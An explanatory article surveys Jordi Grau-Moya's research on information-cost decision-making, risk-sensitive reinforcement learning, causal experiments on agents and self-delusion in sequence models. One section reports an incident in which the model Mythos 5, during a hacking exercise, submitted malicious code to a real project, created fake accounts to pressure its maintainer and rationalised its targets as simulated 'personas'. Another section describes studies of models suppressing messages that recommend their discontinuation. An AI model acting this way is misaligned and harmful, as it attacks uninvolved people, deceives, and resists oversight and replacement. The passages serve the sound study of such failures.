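# Jordi Grau-Moya on the causes of agent behaviour, delusions in sequence models and universal prediction

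## Who is Jordi Grau-Moya, and how has he modelled decisions under limited computation and risk?

Jordi Grau-Moya is a research scientist at Google DeepMind who studies how artificial agents make decisions and how to identify the causes of their behaviour. He received an engineering degree from the Polytechnic University of Catalonia in Barcelona in 2011, with a thesis on spiking neural networks. In 2017 he completed a doctorate in machine learning and computational neuroscience at two Max Planck Institutes in Tübingen. He then spent three years at PROWLER.io (later renamed Secondmind) in Cambridge, England, where he developed agents whose behaviour a designer can tune. He joined DeepMind in June 2020 to work on AI safety. He describes his focus as the basic mechanisms behind "the analysis and creation of safe AI agents", and he draws on reinforcement learning, causality, information theory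 and statistical mechanics.

Grau-Moya has done nearly all of his research with others. Pedro Ortega, a co-author since the Tübingen years, also worked at DeepMind. *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Delétang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2021) lists all seven authors, including Ortega, under DeepMind Safety Analysis. In 2021 Grau-Moya and his colleagues there also wrote about the causes of agent behaviour and the delusions of sequence models that act. His later papers focus more on meta-learning and universal prediction. The *Jordi Grau-Moya* page on dblp, an index of computer-science publications, lists five papers from 2025, including studies of prompting and of how language models make decisions. His models of bounded and risk-sensitive choice go back to his doctoral thesis, *Decision-Making under Bounded Rationality and Model Uncertainty*.

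In this work, a policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions, often a set of probabilities. A sequence model predicts the next symbol of a sequence from the symbols before it, as a language model does with text.

A barometer illustrates the causal terms. Low air pressure moves the needle and also brings rain. Someone indoors sees the needle but not the pressure, so pressure is a latent variable, an unobserved variable that affects the data. The probability this person gives to low pressure before looking is the prior, and the probability after seeing the needle fall is the posterior. Updating on an observed value is called conditioning, and it also changes what the observer believes about its causes. If the person instead pushes the needle down with a finger, that is an intervention, written do(x). An intervention sets a variable from outside, so the needle's new position gives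 no information about the pressure or the rain. Pressure is also a confounder, a common cause that makes the needle and rain vary together although neither affects the other.

### Bounded rationality as an information cost

Textbook decision theory assumes an agent that always finds the action with the highest expected utility, and finds it for free. An agent with bounded rationality has to pay for the search. In 2013 Ortega and Daniel Braun, another co-author from Tübingen, proposed to count that price as information, and Grau-Moya, Leibfried and Vrancx (2019), in *Soft Q-Learning with Mutual-Information Regularization*, build on their framework. The agent starts from a default policy π0, what it would do without deliberating, and pays for moving to another policy π. The measure of the move is the KL divergence,

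KL(π || π0) = Σ π(a) log [π(a) / π0(a)],

which is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π puts weight on actions that are rare under π0. The agent then maximises

E[U] − (1/β) KL(π || π0),

where U is the utility (or reward) of an action and β sets how cheap deliberation is. The solution weights each default probability by an exponential of the utility: π(a) is proportional to π0(a) exp(βU(a)). The value the agent reaches with it is the free energy, F = (1/β) log Σ π0(a) exp(βU(a)). To see why no other policy does better, one can rewrite the objective for any π as F minus (1/β) times the KL divergence from π to the solution. That divergence is never negative, and it vanishes only at the solution itself.

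Suppose an agent chooses between action A, with reward 1, and action B, with reward 0. Its default is to pick each half the time, and β = 1. The weights are e and 1, so the agent picks A with probability 0.73 and B with probability 0.27. Its expected reward is 0.73, and subtracting a penalty of 0.11 for departing from the default gives a free energy of 0.62. At β = 10 the agent picks A almost always, and the free energy rises to 0.93. At β = 0.1 it stays close to the default, with a free energy of 0.51.

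The KL penalty is an abstract measure of computation. It measures how far a policy departs from the default, and two problems with the same KL divergence may need very different amounts of actual computing. The formula has a single parameter, β, that moves an agent between its default and optimal play, and it is easy to put into learning algorithms.

### Agents that learn their own default

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy from rewards by trial and error over many steps. Many algorithms estimate a Q-value for each action in each state, which is the total reward the agent can expect from there on. Soft Q-learning puts the Q-value in place of U in the formula above. It usually keeps the default uniform, which gives the agent a bonus for spreading probability over all actions. Grau-Moya, Leibfried and Vrancx saw this as a drawback when some actions are rarely useful, because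 it penalises the agent for neglecting them.

They fixed this by learning the default too. For a given policy, the default that minimises the average KL penalty is that policy's own average over the states the agent visits. With this default, the average KL penalty equals the mutual information between states and actions, which measures how much the choice of action depends on the state. An agent in a long corridor can then go right nearly all the time without penalty, because the penalty applies only to behaviour that varies with its location. In practice, the algorithm moves the default slightly towards the current policy after every step and draws exploratory moves from the default instead of choosing them uniformly. It also raises β as the errors in the Q-values shrink, so the penalty fades late in training.

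Grau-Moya and colleagues tested the method on two small grid worlds and 19 Atari games, against ordinary soft Q-learning and DQN, a standard deep Q-learning agent without any such penalty. It clearly beat both kinds of baseline in a corridor of 3 by 20 cells, and did about as well as they did in an 8 by 8 grid that required one unusual move exactly once. On Atari, after 50 million steps, its median score relative to human play was about 30% above soft Q-learning and 50% above DQN. It matched soft Q-learning's final score in roughly half the interactions. When each agent was judged by its best snapshot, the method came first in 11 games, soft Q-learning in five and DQN in three. Some of its losses were large, such as on Alien, where it reached 40% of the human score and DQN reached 102%.

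Better exploration seems to explain only a small part of the gain. When Grau-Moya and his colleagues gave soft Q-learning the same exploration scheme on eight of the games, it improved slightly but most of the gap remained, so the learned default seems to matter through its effect on the values themselves. They noted that the method might fail if an action brings a penalty nearly every time but is essential once, because the learned default may make the action so rare that the agent never discovers its use. They suggested that mixing in some uniform exploration might help. The baselines did not include Rainbow, the strongest agent of this family at the time.

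Several companion papers from the PROWLER.io years vary the same objective. In *Mutual-Information Regularization in Markov Decision Processes and Actor-Critic Learning*, Leibfried and Grau-Moya (2019) extended the learned default to actor-critic methods, which train a separate network for the policy. *Balancing Two-Player Stochastic Games with Soft Q-Learning* (2018), written with Leibfried and Haitham Bou-Ammar, extended soft Q-learning to two-player games, where a player's β sets how strong an opponent it is. In *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment*, Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya added a reward for empowerment, roughly the influence an agent's actions have over what happens next. On simulated robots, their agents outperformed leading methods early in training and did about as well at the end.

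### The adversary behind the penalty

Researchers had known for some time that policies trained with such a penalty, called a regularizer, cope better with changes to the task. In *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022), Brekelmans, Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues worked out which changes to the reward a given penalty protects against. They unified and extended earlier results, including those in a 2014 paper by Ortega and Daniel Lee.

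The argument rewrites the KL penalty as a game. An imagined adversary sees the agent's policy and subtracts an amount Δr(a) from the reward of each action, where a negative amount means a raise. The adversary wants the agent to do badly, but it has a budget:

Σ π0(a) exp(βΔr(a)) ≤ 1.

The worst the adversary can do to the agent within that budget is to subtract Δr(a) = (1/β) log [π(a) / π0(a)] from the reward of each action. This lowers the rewards of actions that the agent favours more than the default does, and the adversary has to raise the others. In the example with β = 1, it lowers the reward of A by 0.38 and raises that of B by 0.62. Both actions are now worth 0.62, the free energy, so the agent gains nothing by switching between them, as in a game-theoretic equilibrium. Its mixed policy of 0.73 and 0.27 is a best reply to the adversary. The actions become equally good only when the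 agent's policy is optimal.

Brekelmans and colleagues use this to show that, for any change of rewards within the adversary's budget, the policy still earns at least the value of the original penalised objective, which is 0.62 here. The guarantee doesn't cover changes outside the budget. If the reward of A drops from 1 to 0.5 and B stays at 0, the left side of the constraint is 1.32, which is over the limit, and the agent's expected reward falls to 0.37. However far the adversary raises B, it can't lower A by more than 0.69 within the budget. The guarantee also covers a smaller range of changes as β grows. At β = 10, the worst case lowers A by only 0.07.

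The paper resolves a puzzle in earlier work. An entropy bonus and a KL penalty towards a uniform default produce the same optimal policy because they differ by a constant, but that constant changes the value the guarantee refers to. With the entropy bonus, the objective in the example has a value of 1.31, which is higher than the reward for either action, so the unmodified reward falls outside the guaranteed set. Plots in a 2021 paper by Benjamin Eysenbach and Sergey Levine had suggested that agents trained with an entropy bonus were not robust even to the reward they had trained on. The KL form avoids this problem, and a stronger penalty widens the robust set, as one would expect.

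The authors also trained an agent on a grid with a prize worth 5 and water that carries a penalty of 1. Next to the prize, the implied adversary lowers the reward for stepping towards it and raises the reward for moves towards the water. A designer can use these changes to see what a trained policy is hedged against. This could matter most where the reward is itself an estimate, such as one learned from human preferences, though the errors in such an estimate may not fall within the limits set on the adversary.

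### Risk, ambiguity and human movement

The free energy can also value events that the agent does not control. For example, a fair coin that pays 1 for heads and 0 for tails can take the place of the default policy. β then expresses how far the agent trusts its own probabilities, and it may be negative. At β = 0 the coin is worth its average, 0.5. At β = −1 it is worth 0.38, as if the agent feared that the coin lands tails 73% of the time. That value is the feared coin's expected payoff of 0.27, plus 0.11 for the distortion of the probabilities. At β = 1 the agent is optimistic and the coin is worth 0.62. *Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2016), by Grau-Moya, Leibfried, Genewein and Braun, combined both uses in one planner, with one β for limited deliberation about actions and another for distrust of the agent's model of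 the world.

Grau-Moya, Ortega and Braun (2012) tested whether people behave like this in *Risk-Sensitivity in Bayesian Sensorimotor Integration*. They asked six students in Tübingen to move a robotic handle from a start bar to a goal bar and hit a target on the way. The target's sideways position varied from trial to trial. Sometimes the target stayed in plain view, sometimes participants saw only a brief, blurred flash, and sometimes they saw nothing and had to rely on what they had learned about where targets tend to be. In some blocks of trials, the handle resisted during the second half of the movement, with a strength that depended on where the participant had crossed the halfway line. The resistance grew towards the right in some of these blocks and towards the left in others.

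In the model, a risk-neutral agent may give up some accuracy to save effort, but it shifts its aim by the same amount whether or not it can see the target. A risk-sensitive agent shifts further the less it knows. Five of the six participants behaved like the risk-sensitive agent, aiming accurately when the target was visible and drifting towards the side that took less effort as the view got worse. Without resistance, the drift was close to zero. Grau-Moya and his co-authors summarise the attitude as "why not miss it in the less costly fashion" when the target is probably lost anyway.

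The study had only six participants, and another possible explanation is that they cared less because they expected to miss. Grau-Moya and colleagues thought this unlikely because it would imply that people steer away from a small target they can see clearly, but they did not test whether people do so. They also acknowledged that showing participants the true position after each blind trial might have reduced the bias.

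A later study examined ambiguity, where the probabilities themselves are unknown. In Daniel Ellsberg's classic experiment, most people prefer to bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls rather than on one with an unknown mixture, whichever colour wins. No single belief about the unknown urn can justify both choices, but a negative β can. If the unknown urn were equally likely to hold only winning balls or only losing balls, an agent with β = −1 would value it at 0.38, compared with 0.5 for the known urn.

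In *Decision-Making under Ambiguity Is Modulated by Visual Framing*, Grau-Moya, Ortega and Braun (2016) gave 16 people an urn task of this kind and a movement task, in which they chose between a visible target and a partly or wholly covered one. The penalty for losing was again a handle that resisted movement. When nothing was revealed about the ambiguous option, 13 people significantly preferred the known urn in the urn task, but 13 preferred the covered target in the movement task. Eleven people switched from avoiding ambiguity to seeking it. The researchers then repeated the urn task with 16 participants, eight of them new, and displayed it with the bars from the movement task. Most still chose the ambiguous option, so the switch was due to the visual display rather than the movement.

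In both the urn task and the movement task, the preference faded as more of the ambiguous option was revealed, as the free-energy model predicts. The model fitted the choices better than expected utility did, and it fitted the urn data slightly better than an economic model in which people consider several priors at once. But β is fitted to each person, and the model does not explain why changing the display should reverse its sign. In a control experiment that reversed which colour was rewarded, people tended to avoid the ambiguous option when the bar was fully covered and to seek it when part of the bar showed, and no single β can produce both.

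### Learning a risk-sensitive value from samples

A cautious agent needs to learn such values from experience. It can learn an ordinary average simply by moving its estimate v a small step towards each new sample x. This update doesn't work for the free energy, because a logarithm is applied outside the average and single samples then give biased estimates. A 2002 method by Oliver Mihatsch and Ralph Neuneier makes agents cautious by weighting better-than-expected and worse-than-expected outcomes differently, but the values it learns have no formal link to the free energy.

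Delétang and colleagues proposed the update

v ← v + 2α σ(β(x − v)) (x − v),

where α is the step size and σ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. At β = 0 the function equals one half and the rule is the ordinary one. With a negative β, disappointing samples move the estimate more than pleasing ones. If the samples follow a Gaussian bell curve, the estimate settles exactly at the free energy, which in that case is the mean plus β/2 times the variance. The proof compares samples at equal distances above and below v. The lower ones may be more common and the upper ones may count for more, or the reverse, and at the free energy these two effects cancel at every distance.

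The rule is exact only for Gaussian samples. In the paper's simulation, the estimates settled around the true values for Gaussian samples but missed them for samples spread evenly between −2 and 2, though they still rose with β as they should. For the coin flip at β = −1, the rule settles near 0.37, close to the correct value of 0.38. So the method reliably makes an agent more or less cautious, but β loses its exact meaning outside the Gaussian case.

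Other researchers avoid the bias by learning the exponential of the return, exp(β × return), and taking the logarithm afterwards. In *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, Granados and Pacheco (2026), who call the free energy the entropic risk measure, show that this method can fail badly. At β = 1, a return of 100 gives a number too large for standard 32-bit arithmetic, and with negative β the values shrink towards zero. On CartPole, a simple pole-balancing task, the method learned an optimal policy for only one of the four values of β they tried. Gradients exploded when β was positive and almost vanished when it was negative. Even on a grid of 100 cells, without a neural network, the agent could not reach its goal at β = −10.

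Granados and Pacheco's own method keeps the calculation in logarithms and rescales and clips the gradients. It solved CartPole at all four settings. On three simulated robots, it learned to avoid regions with noisy rewards while earning returns comparable to other cautious methods. They still warn that the exponential is inherently unstable and that their fixes may not be enough in every setting. β also needs tuning for each task. The 2021 rule avoids these huge numbers because its logistic weight stays between 0 and 1, but it is not exact for most distributions.

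## How can experiments show why an agent behaves as it does?

An agent that always reaches its goal may be responding to the goal or to something that happens to accompany it. Its record of successes can't show which, because the record would be the same in either case. In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, Delétang, Grau-Moya, Martic and colleagues (2021) set out a method for telling the two apart by experiment. They did this work because they had too often misread agents' behaviour themselves. Grau-Moya is one of the three equal first authors, and the other six authors include Ortega and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind.

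The analyst treats a trained agent as a black box, observing only its inputs and actions. A simulator runs the agent in its environment. It can save the state of a run and later resume from it with one thing changed, producing several continuations of the same history. The analyst also writes a causal model, with a handful of variables, arrows showing which variables influence which, and probabilities estimated from many simulated runs. Software then uses this model to compute answers to the analyst's questions.

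These questions come in three kinds. Suppose an agent in a maze turns left or right to find a reward. In an association query, the analyst asks how often the agent turns left in runs where the reward is on the left, which is ordinary conditioning. In an intervention query, the analyst asks how often the agent would turn left if they put the reward on the left. In a counterfactual query, the analyst starts from one run, such as a left turn towards a reward on the left, and asks where the same agent would have gone in that run if the reward had been on the right.

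To answer a counterfactual query, the model updates the probabilities of the latent variables based on what happened, changes the variable in question and predicts the outcome again. An analyst with a simulator can instead rewind the run, change the variable and observe the result. Without a simulator, the answer depends entirely on the model, and no later observation can confirm it. Delétang and colleagues acknowledge this drawback.

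### The grass-sand maze

The first experiment uses a T-shaped maze with a reward at one of its two ends. The floor is grass or sand, and its type normally goes with the side the reward is on. The researchers trained two agents, A and B. Both reach the reward in these mazes about 99% of the time, so an observer would probably conclude that both are looking for it.

In the causal model, a hidden confounder C sets both the floor F and the reward's location R. Both may influence T, the end of the maze where the agent finishes. The analyst wants the effect of R on T without the part of the correlation that comes from the floor, and the adjustment formula gives it:

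P(T = left | do(R = left)) = Σ P(T = left | R = left, F = f) P(F = f),

where the sum runs over the two floor types f. The formula takes the agent's behaviour on each floor when the reward is on the left, and averages it using how common each floor is overall. The association P(T = left | R = left) averages the same behaviour, but it uses how common each floor is among mazes with the reward on the left.

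Suppose an agent goes only by the floor, grass and sand are equally common, and the floor points to the correct side in 99 mazes out of 100. The association is 1 × 0.99 + 0 × 0.01 = 0.99, which looks like excellent reward-seeking. The adjustment formula weights the two floors equally and gives 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.5. An agent that goes only by the reward scores 1 on both measures.

Agent A behaved very much like the floor-follower. When the reward was moved independently of the floor, agent A went to it with probability 0.536 when it was on the left and 0.473 when it was on the right, while agent B still went to it with probability 0.996 on both sides. When the floor was changed instead, it almost always determined where agent A went and made almost no difference to agent B, which shows that agent A had learned a shortcut that works only when the floor indicates where the reward is.

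The formula needs some mazes that break the usual pairing, because otherwise there are no runs from which to estimate what the agent does on the unusual floor. In a simulator, the analyst can create such mazes. The formula also assumes that the model includes every cue that C affects and the agent uses. If wall colour also correlated with the reward's side, and the agent relied on wall colour, adjusting for the floor could still give the wrong answer. Moving the reward at random while leaving everything else unchanged would show that the agent wasn't following the reward, even if the analyst had never thought of the walls.

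### Five further experiments

A second maze tests where an agent keeps information. At the start of a wide corridor, the type of floor reveals which end holds the reward, and the agent can't see this cue once it has moved on. One agent has an internal memory. The other has none but also succeeds nearly always, because it walks along a different side of the corridor for each cue, so its position stores the cue. The analyst then pushes each agent to the opposite side. The agent with memory still succeeds with probability 0.996, but the agent without memory succeeds with probability only 0.107 for one cue and 0.004 for the other. An agent that had lost the information would still find the reward about half the time, so these low rates suggest that the push replaced the stored cue with its opposite.

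The generalisation test takes place in a room where the reward can lie anywhere. An agent trained with rewards in a single quadrant collected the reward with probability 0.986 there, 0.711 in a neighbouring quadrant and 0.230 in the opposite one. A more general agent collected it with probability 0.988 in each of the first two quadrants. A figure for a whole quadrant may still hide a corner where the agent always fails, and Delétang and colleagues suggested dividing the room more finely as a next step.

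In the counterfactual case, a gate opens at random to one of two identical rooms, each with a red and a green reward. An unfamiliar agent takes the red reward. Under a model based on earlier data from one red-seeking and one green-seeking agent, the probability that this agent seeks red is 0.996, and the probability that it would also have taken red if the other room had opened is 0.992. The second estimate makes sense only if the agent comes from the population the analyst already knows.

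In another case, two agents, one red and one blue, step left or right at the same moment. The leader chooses freely and the other copies it with occasional errors, but an analyst cannot tell which is which just by watching. If the analyst pushes the red agent left and the blue one goes right, the probability that blue is the leader rises from 0.5 to 0.823. If blue also goes left, the probability falls only to 0.361, because a leader would go left by chance half the time.

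The last case traces a causal pathway. A reward lies behind a door that is sometimes closed, and the agent needs a key to open it. Agent B almost always collects the key, whereas agent A collects it when the door is closed but only about half the time when the door is open. When the analyst stops agent A from taking the key, it gets the reward 49.7% of the time. In ordinary runs where it doesn't take the key, it gets the reward 98.9% of the time, so those runs alone would make the key look useless. Chaining the door's effect on the key with the key's effect on the reward gives 0.234 for agent A and 0.001 for agent B. For agent A, this means that if it always treated the key as it does when the door is open, it would reach the reward about 74% of the time instead of 98%.

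### How far the method reaches

All six experiments take place in small gridworlds, and in most of them the researchers had built or trained the agents to differ in exactly the way the test was meant to detect. The results therefore show that the queries give the right answer when the true explanation is among those the analyst has written down. They provide much less evidence about whether an analyst would find an unknown explanation. The floor in the grass-sand maze was easy to spot as a confounder, but Delétang and colleagues did not expect that to hold in general. They wrote that finding good hypotheses and experiments could be very labour-intensive, and they saw no clear way to automate it.

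They also reported the number of simulated runs but no confidence intervals, and warned that this could lead an analyst to underestimate how likely a failure is. For the leader-and-imitator model, for example, they used 1,000 runs. A failure with a 1-in-1,000 chance of occurring in each run has a 37% chance of never appearing in 1,000 runs.

The method also needs a simulator that the analyst can reset, which rarely exists for an agent acting in the real world. The code released with the work, DeepMind's *Agent Debugger* (2022), includes a notebook that reproduces the experiments. The code supports only Pycoworld, a two-dimensional gridworld, so anyone studying a different kind of agent must first build the environment and its controls.

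Delétang and colleagues argued that the methods carry over to complex cases with proper experimental controls. They named speech synthesisers, groups of agents and the language model GPT-3 as possible subjects, and expected choosing the hypotheses and interventions to be the harder part. The logic does seem to carry over, since random assignment removes a confounder's influence however large the agent is. None of the six experiments tests whether people can choose useful variables for a system that reads and writes free text.

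DeepMind researchers continued to combine causal models with experiments. They defined agents as systems that adapt when the effects of their actions change, and described experiments that could help establish whether a system contains an agent (DeepMind, 2022).

### Replaying a language model's attack

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing language models on hacking exercises. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes how Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the exercise and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. The attempt caused no real-world harm. During the exercise the model referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were part of the test.

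This is the same problem as in the grass-sand maze, because the transcript alone fits two explanations. The model may have attacked because it believed the maintainer was a simulation, or training that rewards finished tasks may have produced both the attack and the convenient claim that the maintainer was simulated.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tried to separate them by changing the information the model had. As in the 2021 report, which they do not cite, they returned to a saved point, changed something and ran the agent from there. A model working on a long task periodically condenses its earlier work into a summary and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious submission and replaced wording that wrongly presented real people as simulated. They then added up to 16 clarifications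 indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the model was on the real internet.

Starting from each edited summary, the researchers let the model continue its task for up to 50 turns, with a simulator generating its tools' responses so that nothing reached the internet. Separately, again starting from each summary, they asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise. They ran 25 continuations for each number of clarifications they tested.

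With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. Yet even with all 16, it still prepared or carried out an attack in every run. Adding a section to the summary that told it not to attack cut this to three runs out of 25. So the summary could change what the model did, and it seems unlikely that the model had ignored the clarifications. This counts against the idea that the attack was an honest mistake about who the maintainer was.

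A model's answer to a direct question does not settle the matter, because it may differ from whatever guides the model during a task. When the researchers asked about the maintainer after every turn of the runs with 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more and more often that the maintainer was simulated. Its arguments were often poor. When asked whether the maintainer was real, it treated a file for an AI coding assistant as a sign of a staged target in 90% of its answers, though many human programmers use such files. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found supported the conclusion that would let the task continue.

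Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training favoured models that reach convenient conclusions. They acknowledge that their evidence for this cause is indirect, because they had no detailed information about the training. A direct test would require changing the training and comparing the resulting models.

The same gap between answers and behaviour appeared in five of the six other models in their main comparison, while Claude Opus 5.5 never continued the attack. The size of the gap depends on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap remained clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

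Comparisons between models are harder to interpret. Across 100 other simulated exercises, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and Opus 5.5 in none. But Anthropic's newer models also reason much more often that they may be in an alignment test. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. Better alignment and better detection of tests would both reduce attacks, and the researchers could not tell how much each contributed.

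### Many factors at once

A replayed incident covers only one situation, and worrying behaviour often has several possible causes. AISI points out that a model may delete important material because of conflicting instructions or a misunderstanding, without working against its users. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) looked for causes on a much larger scale. They built 11 simulated environments, mostly office tasks, in which a model could do something people would disapprove of, such as suppressing a message that recommends discontinuing the model. They varied 12 features of the situation independently and collected more than 600,000 samples from 23 language models.

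The researchers chose each feature's value at random, so no confounder links the features and the adjustment formula is unnecessary. A statistical model then estimates how much each feature changes the odds of misbehaviour and gives a range of uncertainty, which the gridworld experiments lacked. Using odds makes rare and common behaviour comparable. A rise from 1% to 2% roughly doubles the odds, as does a rise from 33% to 50%.

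When a behaviour is rare, researchers can mistake its cause. Suppose a model is under threat of replacement in a scenario, and researchers keep adjusting the scenario until the model misbehaves. If they then remove the threat, misbehaviour will probably become rarer even if the threat had nothing to do with it, because they tuned everything else with the threat present. To limit this, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues tested their adjustments on randomly chosen versions of each scenario and randomly chosen models.

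Six of the 12 features, such as a threat of replacement or the prospect of human review, were strategic, meaning they affect whether misbehaviour would serve a goal. The other six included the date and the amount of irrelevant text. The two groups explained behaviour about equally well, and strategic features did not become more influential in more capable models. The largest effects came from giving the model a goal, creating a conflict between its goals and those of people, telling it to avoid actions people would not approve of, and telling it how independently to act. More capable models were somewhat more sensitive to conflicts of goals, though individual models varied a lot. People still had to choose the 12 features, and the researchers describe the division into strategic and non-strategic features as a judgement call.

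## Why does a sequence model that acts mistake its own actions for evidence?

A hidden cause can link an expert's actions to their results, just as one linked the floor to the reward in the grass-sand maze. A model trained on records of the expert then predicts the expert well but can go badly wrong once it chooses actions itself. Ortega and Braun first pointed out this problem in 2010, and *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explained why it happens and proposed a remedy. Grau-Moya is one of the paper's 19 authors, five of whom were from DeepMind's Safety Analysis team, including him.

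Self-delusion is the error a model makes when it treats its own actions as evidence about the world. Ortega and colleagues open with an imagined fast-food chatbot that says cheeseburgers are on the menu. A customer corrects it, saying the menu has tacos. The chatbot agrees, but returns to cheeseburgers at the next question.

Self-delusion is narrower than hallucination, the usual word for false statements by language models, and it is unrelated to delusions that users may develop while talking to a chatbot. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a model that lacks the name of a research paper's author guesses "Maxwell". The guess is an ordinary hallucination. Self-delusion begins when the model treats the name, now part of its context, as evidence that Maxwell is the author. The name was good evidence in the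 training data because people who name an author usually know who it is.

### The prize and the frog

A prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and the other box holds a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A sequence model learns from records that contain the expert's choice a and the content o of the opened box, but not the prize's location θ, which is a latent variable.

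This model works perfectly as a predictor. It gives each box a probability of one half before the expert moves, and after the expert opens a box, it predicts a prize with certainty.

Now the model has to choose a box. It has no information about where the prize is, so it picks at random. If it then conditions on its own choice as it did on the expert's, it again predicts with certainty that the chosen box holds the prize, even though half the time it will find a frog.

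The expert's choice was informative because the prize's location caused it, but the location had no influence on the model's random pick. The model should therefore treat its pick as an intervention, do(a), which leaves its beliefs about θ unchanged:

P(prize | do(a)) = Σ P(prize | θ, a) P(θ) = 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2.

The same correction works after the model has seen an outcome. The two posteriors, up to a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1, are

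P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a).

The belief update for an expert's action and the update for the agent's own action differ only in the factor P(a | θ), the probability that an expert facing task θ would take action a. An agent that cannot see θ has to leave this factor out for its own actions, but it can still learn from their results.

The right calculation depends on the causal structure. If opening a box made the prize appear in it, the choice would determine θ, and intervening would give the same answer as conditioning. The two also agree when the agent can see the prize's location, because nothing is left to infer. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) gives the same condition for models that predict the effects of actions. Ordinary training on recorded interactions is enough if the model observes the full state, nothing unobserved affects both action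 and outcome, and the data cover the relevant cases.

Ortega and colleagues compare the correction to a mechanism in the brain. The motor system sends the sensory system a copy of each command, so the brain does not mistake its own movements for outside events. This may be why people can't tickle themselves.

### A bandit with five arms

The two-box example is an extreme case because the expert never errs. Ortega and colleagues also worked through a multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among slot-machine arms with unknown payouts. One of the five arms pays out with probability 0.75 and the other four with probability 0.25. The expert knows which arm is best but pulls it with probability 0.6, and each of the others with probability 0.1.

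A model that imitates this expert but has no information about which arm is best starts by giving each arm a 0.20 probability of being the best. Suppose it pulls arm 3 and gets no reward.

| Treatment of the pull | Weight of "arm 3 is best" | Weight of each other arm | New belief in arm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning | 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.030 | 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.015 | 0.33 |
| Intervention | 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.050 | 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.150 | 0.08 |

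Under conditioning, a failed pull makes the model more confident in the arm that failed. The expert is six times as likely to pull arm 3 if that arm is the best, but a failure is only three times as likely if it isn't. Each failure therefore doubles the odds that arm 3, rather than any given other arm, is the best, and five failures in a row would raise the model's probability that arm 3 is best to 0.89. Under intervention, each failure cuts those odds to a third.

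The report shows three runs of 20 pulls for each method. Two of the three conditioning runs settled on a wrong arm, and one of these pulled arm 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds and won five times. All three intervention runs tried several arms and were mostly pulling the best one by the end. With so few runs, these results only illustrate the calculation.

In *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022), Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues tested the same bandit more thoroughly. They trained a neural network with memory to copy the expert, generated new expert data for every update so that a shortage of data couldn't explain a failure, and averaged ten training runs. When the network had to choose for itself, it did much worse than the expert and closely tracked the policy that conditioning predicts. This directly tests self-delusion in a trained network, although in a small problem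 built to produce it.

An agent that treats its actions as interventions can choose its next action by drawing a value of θ at random from its current beliefs and doing what the expert would do if that value were true. This is Thompson sampling, a method for balancing exploration against reward, which Ortega and colleagues derive from the causal argument. The resulting policy approaches the expert's under broad conditions but doesn't surpass it, so in the bandit it would end up pulling the best arm 60% of the time. Vuorio and colleagues add that the policy may not identify the task as fast as possible, because doing so could require more deliberate exploration.

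### Teaching the difference

A trained network maps a history to a prediction, and nobody can make it treat part of that history as an intervention afterwards. It has to learn the difference between interventions and evidence during training. Ortega and colleagues do this with meta-learning, in which one network trains on many tasks so that it can adapt to a new one from context.

Each training run begins with a random task θ, which the expert sees and the agent doesn't. The agent assigns probabilities to the expert's next action, draws an action from them and carries it out. The expert then reveals the action ā they would have taken in the same situation, and the agent receives a penalty of −log P(ā), where P(ā) is the probability it had given to ā. The trainer then discards ā, and the run continues from the agent's action. Ortega and colleagues call this counterfactual teaching, because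 the expert's action never takes place. For observations they use factual teaching, where the penalty depends on the probability the agent gave to what actually happened.

This works because the agent cannot see θ, so its own actions reveal nothing about θ beyond what the earlier observations revealed. The expert's answers depend on θ, so to predict them the network has to infer the task from the outcomes in its history. Ortega and colleagues prove that the best possible network gives exactly the interventional probabilities if it is flexible enough to represent them.

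An older method, DAgger, also asks an expert what to do in situations the learner has reached. It is meant to stop small mistakes from leading the learner into unfamiliar situations, and it helps less as the learner's predictions improve. Better predictions don't remove self-delusion, because a larger network trained on more recordings learns the expert's P(a | θ) more precisely but still applies it to its own actions, treating them as evidence about θ.

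### Recordings without an expert

Often the agent has only recordings of an expert and can't ask the expert what to do. Suppose the expert in a bandit recording first pulls arm 2, but the agent in training picks arm 4. The recording doesn't show what reward arm 4 would have given or what the expert would have done next. Switching to a recording that starts with arm 4 doesn't solve the problem, because arm 4 is more likely to be the best arm in that recording. Even a dataset containing every possible sequence would have this bias. Ortega and colleagues called this an open problem and concluded that a solution needs assumptions about the hidden variables.

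Vuorio and colleagues found that the interventional policy can be recovered exactly from infinitely many expert recordings if the hidden variable stays fixed throughout each recording and each recording covers every combination of state and action infinitely often. In a long bandit recording, for example, an analyst can count how often each arm gives a reward and, separately, how often the expert pulls it. To recover the policy, a new agent looks for recordings whose rewards match what it has seen so far, ignores how well its own actions match, and imitates the experts in those recordings.

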